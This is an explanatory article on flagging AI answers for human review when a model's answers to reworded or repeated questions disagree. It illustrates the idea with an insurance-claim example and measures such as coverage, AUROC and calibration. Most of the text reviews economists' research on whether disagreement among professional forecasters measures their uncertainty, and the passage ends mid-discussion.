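# Disagreement across rephrasings as a trigger for human review of AI answers

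## What does it mean to call in a human because a model's answers vary?

A review trigger is a rule that sends an AI system's answer, or an action it is about to take, to a person when a score crosses a threshold. Organisations want such rules because language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produce text much faster than people can check it. Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026) describes an ordinary case in which a customer emails to ask whether a policy covers storm damage to a building, and an employee has AI draft a reassuring reply. An insurer that gets ten such emails a day can have an expert read every draft, but one that gets ten thousand has to choose which drafts the expert reads and send the rest unchecked.

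One way to choose which answers a person should review is to ask the model the same thing several times and call a person when the answers differ. *UQLM* (2025) describes a ready-made software package from the American healthcare company CVS Health that scores each response from 0 to 1, in one of its modes by how consistent repeated responses are. This approach assumes that responses that resemble each other are more likely to be right than a response that differs from them, as *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) spells out. Economists have long argued over a similar assumption about professional forecasters.

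### The rule, step by step

A simplified hospital policy, which Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, used to test language models, supplies a case with a known right answer. The policy pays when sickness or accidental injury puts the customer in hospital. It excludes injuries that arise from certain activities, police service among them. A customer who is a police officer goes to hospital because his son has bitten him in the ankle. The policy applies, since the bite had nothing to do with police work. Suppose the insurer puts the question to a model in five wordings:

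1. I am a police officer and went to hospital because my son bit my ankle. Does my policy apply?
2. My son bit my ankle and I ended up in hospital. I work as a police officer. Will the policy pay?
3. Does this policy pay for a hospital stay after a bite from the customer's son, if the customer is a police officer?
4. A police officer goes to hospital with an ankle bite from his son. Is his claim valid?
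5. Would you reject a claim from a police officer whose son put him in hospital by biting his ankle?

Before comparing the replies, the program has to turn each one into a verdict ("pays" or "does not pay"), because a "no" to the fifth wording means the same as a "yes" to the other four. Free-text replies need similar treatment, because "USA" and "The United States" are the same answer. The agreement rate is the share of verdicts that match the most common one, so if three verdicts are "pays" and two are "does not pay", the rate is 0.6.

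The last step compares that number with the threshold. If the insurer has chosen 0.8, at least four of the five verdicts must match. Only three do, so the case goes to a claims specialist. If four had matched, the majority verdict would have gone to the customer without anyone reading it first.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, writes the same rule as a formula. For a question x and k attempts, the score s(x) is the largest share of the k answers that any single answer receives, and the system accepts that answer when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. The score is imprecise when k is small. A model that gives one verdict on 70% of its attempts will produce at least four matching verdicts out of five about 56% of the time, so the same question may pass on one run and be stopped on the next. Even with ten attempts, Mehta's general bound on this sampling error is ±0.43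 at 95% confidence.

### Asking again and asking differently

The insurer could also have sent the first wording five times, which is called resampling. Because the question stays identical, any change in the answer comes from the randomness with which a model picks its words. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and setting it to zero is meant to remove most of it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled 500 hard questions from real court cases and found that leading models of the time sometimes changed their verdict on which party should win, even at temperature zero.

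Rewording a question keeps its meaning and its right answer. How much it changes a model's answers depends heavily on the model and the wordings. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models in nine question forms, some as convoluted as "do you disagree" followed by a statement containing "not". The models were mostly small and older, with GPT-4 the strongest. Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same verdict in all nine forms. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on current Australian clinical policy, reports that ten models were steadier in July 2026, with answers that stayed consistent under rewording 67% to 93% of the time, though on only 15 items.

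The two kinds of variation add up. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split the total variance of a model's answers into the average variance within a wording and the variance between wordings:

Var(answer) = average over wordings of Var(answer, given the wording) + Var over wordings of (average answer, given the wording)

In the ankle bite example, suppose each of the five wordings is asked ten times, with "pays" scored as 1 and "does not pay" as 0. If a model answers "pays" every time in three wordings and never in the other two, its overall share of "pays" is 60% and its variance is 0.24, all of it between wordings. An insurer that only repeated the customer's own wording would get the same answer every time, and the outcome of the claim would depend on how the customer phrased the question. A second model that answers "pays" six times out of ten in every wording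 has the same overall share and variance, but all the variation is within wordings, so repeating one wording would reveal it.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and error

Disagreement among a model's answers is easy to confuse with uncertainty or error. Disagreement is how much the answers differ from one another. Uncertainty is how widely the model's probability spreads over the possible outcomes, and a handful of answers gives only indirect evidence of it. Judging whether an answer is wrong requires comparing it with the right answer, which has to come from outside the model.

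A model that always repeats its answer can be much less accurate than one whose answers vary. In a test from October 2026, reported in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues ran several models three times on 52 difficult diagnostic cases. Laya, a small model, gave the same answer in all three runs on every case but was right on only 9.6% of them, exactly what random guessing would achieve. GPT-6 Sol was the most accurate model in the test, at 76.9%, and changed its answer on six of the 52 cases.

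A single model's runs can agree or vary, and its answers can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Mehta ran AI agents, models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as search, ten times on each of 200 questions. The table below gives his percentages for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B. He counted the runs on a question as agreeing if they followed at most two distinct sequences of actions and as varying if they followed four or more. The table leaves out questions with exactly three. These figures measure agreement between sequences of actions, used here as a proxy for agreement between answers.

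| | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Goes out unread, no harm done (Claude 67.5%, Llama 25%) | Goes out unread: the error gets through (Claude 10%, Llama 5.5%) |
| **Runs vary** | Goes to a person who has nothing to correct: wasted time (Claude 10.5%, Llama 38%) | Goes to a person who can correct it (Claude 5.5%, Llama 14%) |

If people reviewed the bottom row, Claude's reviewers would receive 16% of the questions, and the majority answer would already be right in about two thirds of them. They could fix errors on 5.5% of all questions but would not see the errors on another 10%. Llama's reviewers would receive 52% of the questions, nearly three quarters of which would need no correction, but they would see most of that model's errors. Raising the threshold moves cases from the top row to the bottom one, but it cannot move an answer that is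 wrong on every attempt, because an agreement rate of 1 meets any threshold.

### Measuring how well a trigger works

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a person, and the error rate among accepted answers is the share of those cases that it gets wrong. Madrid-García and colleagues gave 172 Spanish examination questions to Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option on a list, and accepted an answer when its probability was at least 0.90. This probability is the model's own confidence and isn't based on repeated answers, but coverage and error rate are calculated the same way. Jev had 130 answers accepted, a coverage of 76%, and two of them were wrong, an error rate of 1.5%. The other 42 would have gone to a rheumatologist, who would have found 10 errors and 32 answers that needed no correction. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from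 Clinical Narratives* (2026) adds a third measure, the fall in accepted errors compared with accepting every answer. For Jev that is (12 − 2) / 12, or 83%.

Accepting a larger share of answers without human review, which is called higher coverage, lets more errors through. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), 7.3% of all 1,218 answers were wrong, compared with 2.6% of the most confident 80% and none of the most confident 35%. When agreement is the score, coverage can jump sharply between one threshold and the next. By Purushothama and colleagues' counts for GPT-4, requiring all nine question forms to agree would have accepted 5 of the 138 insurance scenarios, while requiring eight would have accepted 68 and requiring seven would have accepted 125. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that coverage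 also leaves out what happens after the handover, when a tired reviewer may approve a wrong answer.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. It doesn't depend on any one threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. In a small example, the warning score is one minus the agreement rate, three right answers have agreement rates of 1, 1 and 0.8, and two wrong answers have rates of 0.6 and 1. There are six pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.6 has the higher warning score in all three of its pairs. The wrong answer at 1 ties with two right answers, which count half each, and scores lower than the third. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Cox and colleagues used AUROC to compare repeating a question in one wording with rephrasing it. With six answers per trivia question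 from a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, six repeats of one wording gave an AUROC of 0.79, and one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.85.

Cox and colleagues call that result calibration, but the word usually means how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A model that states 0.9 confidence in each of a hundred answers is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right and overconfident if 60 are.

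A score can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the answers. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.97 and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.93. The AUROC is 1, yet the average confidence is 0.96 and half the answers are wrong. Madrid-García and colleagues found a similar problem in Microsoft-Decision-1, which had an AUROC of 0.81 on the 52 diagnostic cases but an average confidence of 73% and an accuracy of 40%. Conversely, a model that gave every one of those answers a confidence of 0.40 would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which to check. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that AUROC held steady at 0.73 to 0.76 along a chain of three questions, while calibration was worst on the last.

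Which property matters depends on how an insurer words its rule. "Review the least confident fifth" needs only a good ranking. "Accept anything above 0.90" treats the score as a probability, yet four of the 15 answers that Microsoft-Decision-1 scored above 0.90 were wrong. Agreement rates are especially unsuitable as probabilities. With five yes-or-no verdicts, the rate can never fall below 0.6, so 0.6 is the worst possible score and should not be read as 60% confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, makes the same point about four-option questions, where the minimum is about one quarter, and treats agreement as a score to test against results.

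### What the rule has going for it, and the main objection

The practical case for the rule is strong. It needs only the text that the model returns, so it works on a commercial model whose internal probabilities the customer cannot see. It needs no extra training and, when it runs, no answer key, which an insurer using the model would not have. It does add delay and costs money; Mehta puts three runs of one of his agents at between 3 and 15 cents a question. When the verdicts on the ankle bite split, at least one of them is certainly wrong, because all the wordings share one right answer. Ding, who is sceptical of agreement as a measure of confidence, still found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve of his comparisons. He also found that a system that stopped asking once the answers had converged used 60% fewer attempts with no more errors.

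Agreement across rephrasings does not show that an answer is right, though, because all five matching verdicts may be wrong. Ding lists reasons why a model might repeat a mistake, including a misconception absorbed in training and a habit of favouring options in certain positions. Rewording the question may not correct either one. How often matching answers are wrong differs between models and tasks, so it has to be measured.

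The ankle bite is an example. Kant and colleagues asked seven models that question and eight others about the policy, ten times each, without changing the wording. Five of the models, all from 2024, got seven of the nine right in every trial and always missed the same two, the bite and a claim from a man who had punched himself in the face to impress his friends. Resampling gave no warning of either error with these models. It would have helped with DeepSeek-R1, which got the punch right in three trials of ten. Its agreement rate on that question could not exceed 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged the claim for review. OpenAI's o1-preview was right about the bite in nine trials of ten and wrong about the punch in nine of ten, so if its wrong answers about the punch matched, a correct answer and a mistaken one had the same agreement rate of 0.9.

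## Is disagreement among forecasters the same thing as uncertainty?

Economists faced a version of the insurer's problem decades before language models existed. A published forecast is usually a single number, such as 3% inflation next year, with no indication of how sure the forecaster is. But when several people forecast the same figure, anyone can calculate how much their forecasts differ. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a series of studies treated that spread as a measure of "inflation uncertainty" and used it to explain employment, output and interest rates. Many used data from the Livingston survey, a twice-yearly poll of economists by the newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston.

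Bomberger and Frazer (1981) defended using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty by showing that the spread of the Livingston inflation forecasts moved closely with the size of the forecasters' past errors, with a squared correlation of 0.77. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, found this suggestive but inconclusive. Past errors are only one source of uncertainty, and a forecaster with a good record may still become unsure when economic policy is about to change. Errors in the Livingston forecasts also tended to persist from one survey to the next, which could account for much of the correlation. A better test would compare the disagreement among forecasters with each forecaster's own uncertainty, and one American survey made that possible.

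### A survey that asks for a number and for probabilities

The *Survey of Professional Forecasters* is the oldest quarterly survey of forecasts for the whole US economy. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, started it in 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, took it over in 1990. The respondents forecast for a living (Croushore and Stark, 2019, *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). Some work for banks or forecasting firms, others work for manufacturers or trade associations, and a few are academics. In a special survey in 2009, most respondents said they start with a quantitative model and then adjust its output using their judgement.

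Each forecaster gives a point forecast, which is a single number, and for some variables also a density forecast, which divides 100% of probability among ranges of outcomes. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) drew on 32 forecasters. Their median point forecast for output growth in 2026 was 2.1%, and they also spread their probabilities over 11 ranges of growth. If two forecasters both expect 2.1%, one who puts nearly all the probability on the range around it is much surer than one who gives substantial probability to a recession.

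The same person answers both questions at the same time, so researchers can compare the answers directly. They can also use an identification number to follow a person from one survey to the next without learning who it is. The economist Owen Lamont found evidence that some forecasters in a *Business Week* survey, which printed their names, reported extreme numbers to attract publicity. Croushore and Stark report that Stark applied Lamont's method to the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of this, so differences between its forecasts are more likely to be differences of opinion.

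### Four combinations

Zarnowitz and Lambros define consensus as the degree to which different people's point forecasts agree. They measure disagreement, the opposite, by the standard deviation of those forecasts, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. They measure uncertainty, the spread of an individual's own probabilities, by the standard deviation of each person's density forecast, averaged over the panel. Either disagreement or uncertainty can be high while the other is low, as they illustrate with curves for three imaginary forecasters.

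Suppose three people forecast inflation of 2.9%, 3.0% and 3.1%. If each considers anything outside 2.5% to 3.5% very unlikely, disagreement and uncertainty are both low. If each considers anything from 0% to 6% quite possible, disagreement is still low, but uncertainty is high. Now suppose the forecasts are 1%, 3% and 5%. If the forecasters' ranges are wide, disagreement and uncertainty are both high. If their ranges are narrow, disagreement is high even though each forecaster is confident, and at least two of the ranges will miss the actual inflation rate.

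Someone who sees only the point forecasts can't tell the first case from the second, and would mistake three very unsure people for three confident ones. Zarnowitz and Lambros had a reason to hope this would be rare. If a run of accurate forecasts makes people more confident and draws their forecasts together, and a run of failures does the opposite, then disagreement and uncertainty will usually rise and fall together. Whether they do so in practice is an empirical question.

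### The results for 1969 to 1981

To answer this question, Zarnowitz and Lambros used the 80 people who took part in at least 12 of the 51 surveys between late 1968 and mid-1981. They supplied 1,705 usable density forecasts for inflation and 1,673 for growth in gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output. GNP here is in current dollars, so its growth includes inflation.

A forecaster might give a 20% chance to inflation between 4% and 5%, 60% to between 5% and 6%, and 20% to between 6% and 7%. Treating all values within a range as equally likely, as Zarnowitz and Lambros did, gives a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Comparing disagreement with uncertainty makes sense only if each person's point forecast marks the centre of their distribution, and for most people it did. Only about one in four regular respondents had a gap of more than a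 percentage point between their point forecast and that centre in 20% or more of their answers.

The table gives the averages in percentage points. All the forecasts are for the change from one calendar year to the next. The panel made the longest-range forecasts in the last quarter of the preceding year and the shortest-range ones in the third quarter of the year being forecast.

| Quarters ahead | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: average individual uncertainty | GNP: disagreement | GNP: average individual uncertainty |
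|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Disagreement was usually smaller than uncertainty. For inflation over all horizons, disagreement was 0.54 and uncertainty was 0.84, so an economist who used the spread of point forecasts to measure uncertainty would have underestimated it by more than a third. The gap was widest for the shortest forecasts. The one exception was GNP four quarters ahead, where disagreement (1.14) was larger than the uncertainty in the forecasters' own distributions (0.98).

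Disagreement also varied much more from year to year. For inflation three quarters ahead, the yearly figures for disagreement had a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for individual uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros thought the steadier measure more believable, because the economy has considerable inertia and experienced observers know it. That is a judgement about what uncertainty should look like, and a critic could reply that the 1970s gave people good reason to suddenly become much less sure.

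### Does disagreement rise and fall with uncertainty?

A measure that is always too low may still be useful, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees low still shows which days are hot. So it matters more whether disagreement is high when uncertainty is high.

Zarnowitz and Lambros fitted a straight line to the yearly figures:

average individual uncertainty = a + b × disagreement

Where the slope b differed reliably from zero, it was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. With all horizons pooled, the line for inflation had an intercept of 0.74 and a slope of 0.18. If disagreement doubled from 0.35 to 0.70 points, predicted uncertainty would rise only from about 0.80 to about 0.87. Anyone who assumed that uncertainty had doubled too would greatly overestimate the change.

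Still, disagreement and uncertainty tended to rise together. Their pooled correlation was 0.53 for inflation and 0.71 for GNP, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Part of the correlation comes from pooling forecasts with different horizons, because both disagreement and uncertainty tend to be larger for longer forecasts. But when Zarnowitz and Lambros allowed for the horizon, the slopes shrank only from 0.18 to 0.13 for inflation and from 0.21 to 0.17 for GNP. The evidence within individual horizons is mixed. Each horizon had only 10 to 13 years of data, and for the shortest forecasts both correlations were slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero.

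They found a closer match when they compared disagreement in the Livingston survey with uncertainty in their own, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.85 depending on which forecasts they paired. They took this as support for the economists who had relied on Livingston's numbers, but advised caution because the comparison used 13 observations, two surveys with different formats and two different price indices. Disagreement again exaggerated the swings in uncertainty, rising by 3.5 to 5.5 points in the Livingston survey for each extra point of uncertainty in theirs.

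Measuring disagreement instead of uncertainty could change a conclusion about the economy. Many economists believed that people become less sure about inflation when they expect more of it. The density forecasts supported this, with a pooled correlation of 0.65 between expected inflation and uncertainty. When Zarnowitz and Lambros ran the same test on the same people's point forecasts, the correlation between expected inflation and disagreement was only 0.17, too weak to support the idea.

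### Splitting the error in two

These results leave open why disagreement should fall short of uncertainty, and when the shortfall matters. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, answered both questions with a short derivation. Call the outcome A and the forecast of person i Fᵢ. The forecaster's error is the difference between the two, and it has two parts:

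A − Fᵢ = λ + εᵢ

The shared error λ is the same for every forecaster and comes from events that nobody on the panel foresaw, such as an oil embargo that pushes inflation above every forecast. The individual error εᵢ comes from one forecaster's model, data or judgement.

The derivation assumes that the shared and individual errors both average zero, so neither the panel nor any member is persistently too high or too low. It also assumes that the individual errors are uncorrelated with the shared error and with each other. Without the last assumption, anything that pushes two forecasters the same way would be counted as individual error.

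Variance, the square of the standard deviation, adds up when the parts are uncorrelated. One forecaster's uncertainty, expressed as the variance of the error that he or she may make, is therefore

Var(A − Fᵢ) = Var(λ) + Var(εᵢ)

Averaging over all N forecasters leaves the first term unchanged, because it is the same for everybody:

average uncertainty = Var(λ) + average of Var(εᵢ)

Now compare two forecasts. Since Fᵢ = A − λ − εᵢ, the difference between person 1 and person 2 is

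F₁ − F₂ = ε₂ − ε₁

The outcome and the shared error have both dropped out. However large λ may be, it moves no forecast relative to any other. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the point forecasts (the sum of squared distances from their mean, divided by N − 1), therefore depends only on the individual errors, and its expected value is exactly the average of Var(εᵢ). Putting that into the previous line gives Lahiri and Sheng's result:

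**uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared error**

Disagreement is therefore one component of uncertainty, and it understates uncertainty by however much the forecasters expect to be wrong together. This fits most of the table above, but not GNP four quarters ahead, where disagreement was larger than uncertainty. Expected disagreement should never be larger, because the difference is a variance and can't be negative. With 11 yearly observations, the excess may be partly chance. Otherwise, an assumption has failed, or people's density forecasts were too narrow. About three quarters of the panel's average errors in those years were underestimates, for both inflation and GNP, which is some evidence against the assumption that errors average zero.

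### An identity that needs no assumptions

A related equation holds for any set of forecasts whatever, once the outcome is known. Write F̄ for the mean forecast and split each error at that point:

A − Fᵢ = (A − F̄) + (F̄ − Fᵢ)

Square both sides and average over the panel. The cross-term vanishes, because the distances of the forecasts from their own mean add up to zero. What remains is

average squared error = squared error of the mean forecast + (1 − 1/N) × disagreement

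The factor (1 − 1/N) appears only because disagreement has N − 1 in its denominator and the average has N. With 30 forecasters the factor is about 0.97, so it hardly matters.

Suppose three people forecast inflation of 2%, 3% and 4%. Their mean is 3% and their disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1. If inflation is 3%, the mean forecast is right and the average squared error is 2/3. If inflation is 6%, the errors are 4, 3 and 2 points, and the average squared error is 29/3, or about 9.7. The equation gives the same figure, with 9 from the squared error of the mean and 2/3 from the disagreement term. Disagreement is the same in both cases, but the average squared error is more than 14 times as large in the second.

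The identity is arithmetic, so it applies equally to one model's repeated numerical answers. It is of limited use for deciding in advance what to check, because the error of the mean forecast is unknown until the outcome arrives. Lahiri and Sheng's formula describes uncertainty before the outcome is known, but it depends on assumptions. Under those assumptions, the formula and the identity agree. The error of the mean forecast includes all of the shared error and 1/N of the average individual variance, and the identity's disagreement term adds the rest of that variance.

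### Calm times and short horizons

The larger the error forecasters are likely to share, the more uncertainty their disagreement leaves out. Suppose a panel forecasts next year's output growth with an average uncertainty of 1.0 and an expected disagreement of 0.3, both measured as variances. The remaining 0.7 is the variance of the shared error, so the spread of the point forecasts would leave out 70% of the uncertainty.

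In the same example, treating the panel as a set of independent measurements would greatly understate the uncertainty in the mean forecast. With 30 forecasters and no shared error, the mean would have a standard error of √(0.3/30), or 0.10 percentage points. Including the shared error raises this to √(0.7 + 0.3/30), or 0.84 points, which is more than eight times as much, and recruiting another 30 forecasters would barely change it.

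Lahiri and Sheng, who also worked with density forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, concluded that disagreement is a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty when the economy is stable and the horizon is short. Stability matters because, by the formula, uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variance of the shared error. If that variance stays the same from year to year, disagreement is too low by a fixed amount, but every rise in it corresponds to an equal rise in uncertainty. If the variance changes, uncertainty can rise sharply while disagreement stays the same, as when everyone knows that a war may start but nobody changes their central forecast.

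If the shared variance were constant, regressing uncertainty on disagreement, both measured as variances, would give a slope of 1. Zarnowitz and Lambros used standard deviations, for which the slope would be disagreement divided by uncertainty, or about 0.6 at their averages for inflation. They found 0.18. The shared variance may well have changed over the years they studied, which include both oil shocks of the 1970s, but the low slope could also have other causes. One is that a panel of a few dozen people gives only a noisy estimate of disagreement, and noise in the explanatory variable flattens a regression line even when the underlying relationship is perfect.

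The forecast horizon should matter because shared shocks accumulate. Someone who forecasts this year's output in August already has figures for about half the year, and only a few months remain in which something can surprise the whole panel, whereas a forecast made the previous November is exposed to more than a year of such surprises. Var(λ) should therefore shrink as the end of the year approaches, and disagreement should make up a growing share of the remaining uncertainty.

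That seems to contradict the earlier table, in which the gap between disagreement and uncertainty was widest for the shortest forecasts. By the identity above, the averages that Zarnowitz and Lambros report imply that a typical individual inflation forecast was off by about 0.6 percentage points one quarter ahead and about 2 points four quarters ahead. The individual density forecasts had average standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.86 at those horizons. Forecasters were thus somewhat too unsure about the next quarter and much too sure about the year ahead, and they hardly narrowed their ranges as the horizon shortened. Part of the short-horizon gap may therefore come from density forecasts that were too wide rather than from shared shocks. Croushore and Stark mention later research in which forecasters revised their stated uncertainty less often than their point forecasts, which would produce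 the same effect.

This weakens both studies a little, because each judges disagreement against density forecasts. Disagreement is still a poor measure of uncertainty at the long horizon. When forecasting inflation four quarters ahead, the panel's members differed from one another by about 0.7 points but missed the outcome by about 2, and most of that error was in the same direction.

### Do forecasters bunch together?

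The decomposition assumes that individual errors are unrelated, which may not hold if forecasters watch each other. Zarnowitz and Lambros raised this possibility to explain why their correlations were not stronger. When the outlook is very uncertain, a forecaster has more reason to fear being the only one who is badly wrong, and so to find out what others expect and stay close to it. Disagreement could then fall as uncertainty rises. They did not test this conjecture.

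The effect on the formula is easy to work out. Suppose every individual error has variance 0.8 and every pair of them has a correlation of 0.5. The forecasters then move together half of the time, so to speak, and expected disagreement is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The other 0.4 has become invisible in the same way as the shared error, although it began as separate people's mistakes. In general,

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared error + average covariance between individual errors

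Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, looked for this behaviour in Consensus Forecasts, a commercial poll that publishes its results every month. They studied forecasts of annual output growth in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan for 1993 to 1996. Each forecaster can make 24 successive forecasts of the same year's growth, one a month, and sees the previous month's group average before making the next. Their model is

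new forecast = constant + w₁ × own last forecast + w₂ × last group mean + w₃ × last group spread + new information

A forecaster who ignores everyone else has a w₂ of zero, because w₂ measures how much a forecaster responds to the group mean. A narrowing gap between someone's forecast and the mean isn't enough to show imitation, since the group may be moving towards that person.

Gallo and colleagues found that forecasters were drawn towards the previous month's mean. They warn that a whole group can settle on a wrong value this way, and that averaging the forecasts will not remove an error they all share. They also object to the common use of the spread of forecasts as a standard error, since the forecasts are not independent. In their data the spread narrowed as the end of the year approached. Some of that narrowing surely reflected growing certainty, because information accumulates over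 those months. But imitation also narrows the spread without improving anyone's forecast, and an outsider might mistake that for growing certainty too.

*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that evidence of imitation among forecasters is hard to interpret. Forecasters may cluster because they read the same statistics. They may also appear to move towards the group without looking at it. Suppose that each person's forecast contains new random noise every time. Someone whose noise was unusually high in May will probably produce a lower number in June, because the June noise is likely to be more ordinary. A statistical test may count this as a move towards the mean and falsely detect herding. Clements shows that standard tests give such false positives for several kinds of independent behaviour, including updating one's information only occasionally. When he applied such tests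 to inflation and output forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1981 to 2013, and allowed for these false positives, the results did not support herding.

That is reassuring about this survey, but it doesn't refute the finding on Consensus Forecasts, which concerns different people, different years and a monthly cycle that gives forecasters more chances to see each other's forecasts. The main problem also remains, because thirty people who independently read the same misleading statistics will make the same mistake without any imitation. In Lahiri and Sheng's terms, that mistake is shared error.

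In *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (2015), Clements applied one herding test to annual forecasts of output growth and inflation. The test suggested that forecasters tend to overstate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tend to herd. This finding is tentative because his later warning about false alarms applies to tests of this kind. If it is right, exaggeration increases disagreement at long horizons, where disagreement misses the most shared error, and herding reduces it at the shortest horizon, where Lahiri and Sheng would trust it most.

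## Have later surveys supported disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty?

Most researchers who have revisited the question since 1987 have concluded that disagreement is a poor stand-in for uncertainty, but two studies support its use. In 1996 William Bomberger, who had defended the practice with Frazer fifteen years earlier, went back to the Livingston survey and again found disagreement useful. He related it to the variance of the forecast errors that followed, so his result doesn't depend on anyone's stated probabilities.

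In 2003, Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind used stated probabilities from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering more years than Zarnowitz and Lambros had. They fitted a bell curve to each person's probabilities for inflation, took its width as that person's uncertainty, and measured disagreement by how far apart the centres of the curves lay. Rich and Tracy (2006) report in *The Relationship between Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty* that the correlation between the two was 0.60 in first-quarter surveys and between 0.46 and 0.68 in the others. Disagreement therefore accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in uncertainty, and Giordani and Söderlind thought it was a better stand-in than its reputation suggested.

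Rich and Tracy object to fitting bell curves because it requires probabilities in at least three ranges, and 21% of respondents used two or fewer. When they merged the ranges to a common width to make all years comparable, that share rose to almost half. They also point out that economists who use disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty calculate it from published point forecasts, not from the centres of fitted curves.

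### Two ways of measuring, two answers

In their own test, Rich and Tracy matched each US forecaster's point forecast of inflation with the same person's density forecast, using surveys from late 1968 to 2003. They kept 4,227 pairs and measured disagreement and uncertainty in two ways.

The first way measures disagreement as the variance of the point forecasts. To find uncertainty, they averaged the forecasters' density forecasts into a single distribution, calculated its variance and subtracted disagreement. The result is the average variance of the individual distributions, provided that each point forecast is the mean of that forecaster's distribution.

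The second way uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that depends on how evenly probability is spread over the ranges:

entropy = sum over all ranges of p × ln(1/p)

A forecast that puts 100% probability on one range has an entropy of 0. Splitting the probability equally between two ranges gives 0.69, and splitting it equally among four gives 1.39. Disagreement is calculated by applying the same formula to the share of point forecasts in each range. The table shows the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty under each method.

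| Quarters ahead | Using variances | Using entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

For forecasts two quarters ahead, disagreement explains about 1% of the variation in uncertainty by the first method and 68% by the second, although both use the same people's answers. Rich and Tracy could not say which method was better. But they noted that almost everyone who uses disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty measures it by a variance or standard deviation, the kind of measure they found to be most weakly related to uncertainty.

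They attribute the contrast to the variance-based measure of uncertainty, which fluctuates more. Outliers may also contribute. If 19 people forecast 3% and one forecasts 5%, the variance is 0.2. If that one person forecasts 9% instead, the variance is 1.8, but the entropy is the same as long as no one else's forecast falls in the same range as theirs. The subtraction may matter too, because any error that makes measured disagreement too high makes measured uncertainty too low by the same amount. That would weaken the correlation even if the true link were strong.

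### The European survey

The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its own Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1999, asking for point and density forecasts of euro-area inflation, output growth and unemployment. Some of its questions are about a period that is always one year ahead, which avoids a problem with the American survey that Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) describe in *Surveys of Professionals*. The American density questions are about calendar years, so the horizon shrinks with each survey until the target year changes, and this alone tends to make disagreement and uncertainty fall together.

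The European results are much less favourable. In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty* (2012; later version with Joshua Abel, 2016), Rich, Song and Tracy studied inflation and growth forecasts from 1999 to 2011 and found only a very weak relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, extends the inflation series to 2013. The correlation was about zero over the whole period and negative up to mid-2007. Disagreement jumped during the financial crisis and then fell back to roughly its old range, while average uncertainty stayed nearly 50% above its pre-crisis level. The Banque de France, using the same survey up to the end of 2025, similarly reported less disagreement but heightened uncertainty.

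Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, also found that disagreement was generally a poor stand-in for uncertainty in data from 1999 to 2018. The strength of the link depended on the variable, the forecast horizon, the measure of spread, and whether he calculated disagreement from point forecasts or from the means of the density forecasts. People joining and leaving the panel made little difference.

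These studies compare averages for the whole panel, which might hide a link between disagreement and uncertainty for individual forecasters. Rich and Tracy looked for one in the surveys from 1999 to 2017 in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2018, revised version published 2021). They measured a forecaster's disagreement as the average distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's, and uncertainty as the width of the range containing the middle half of the person's probability distribution.

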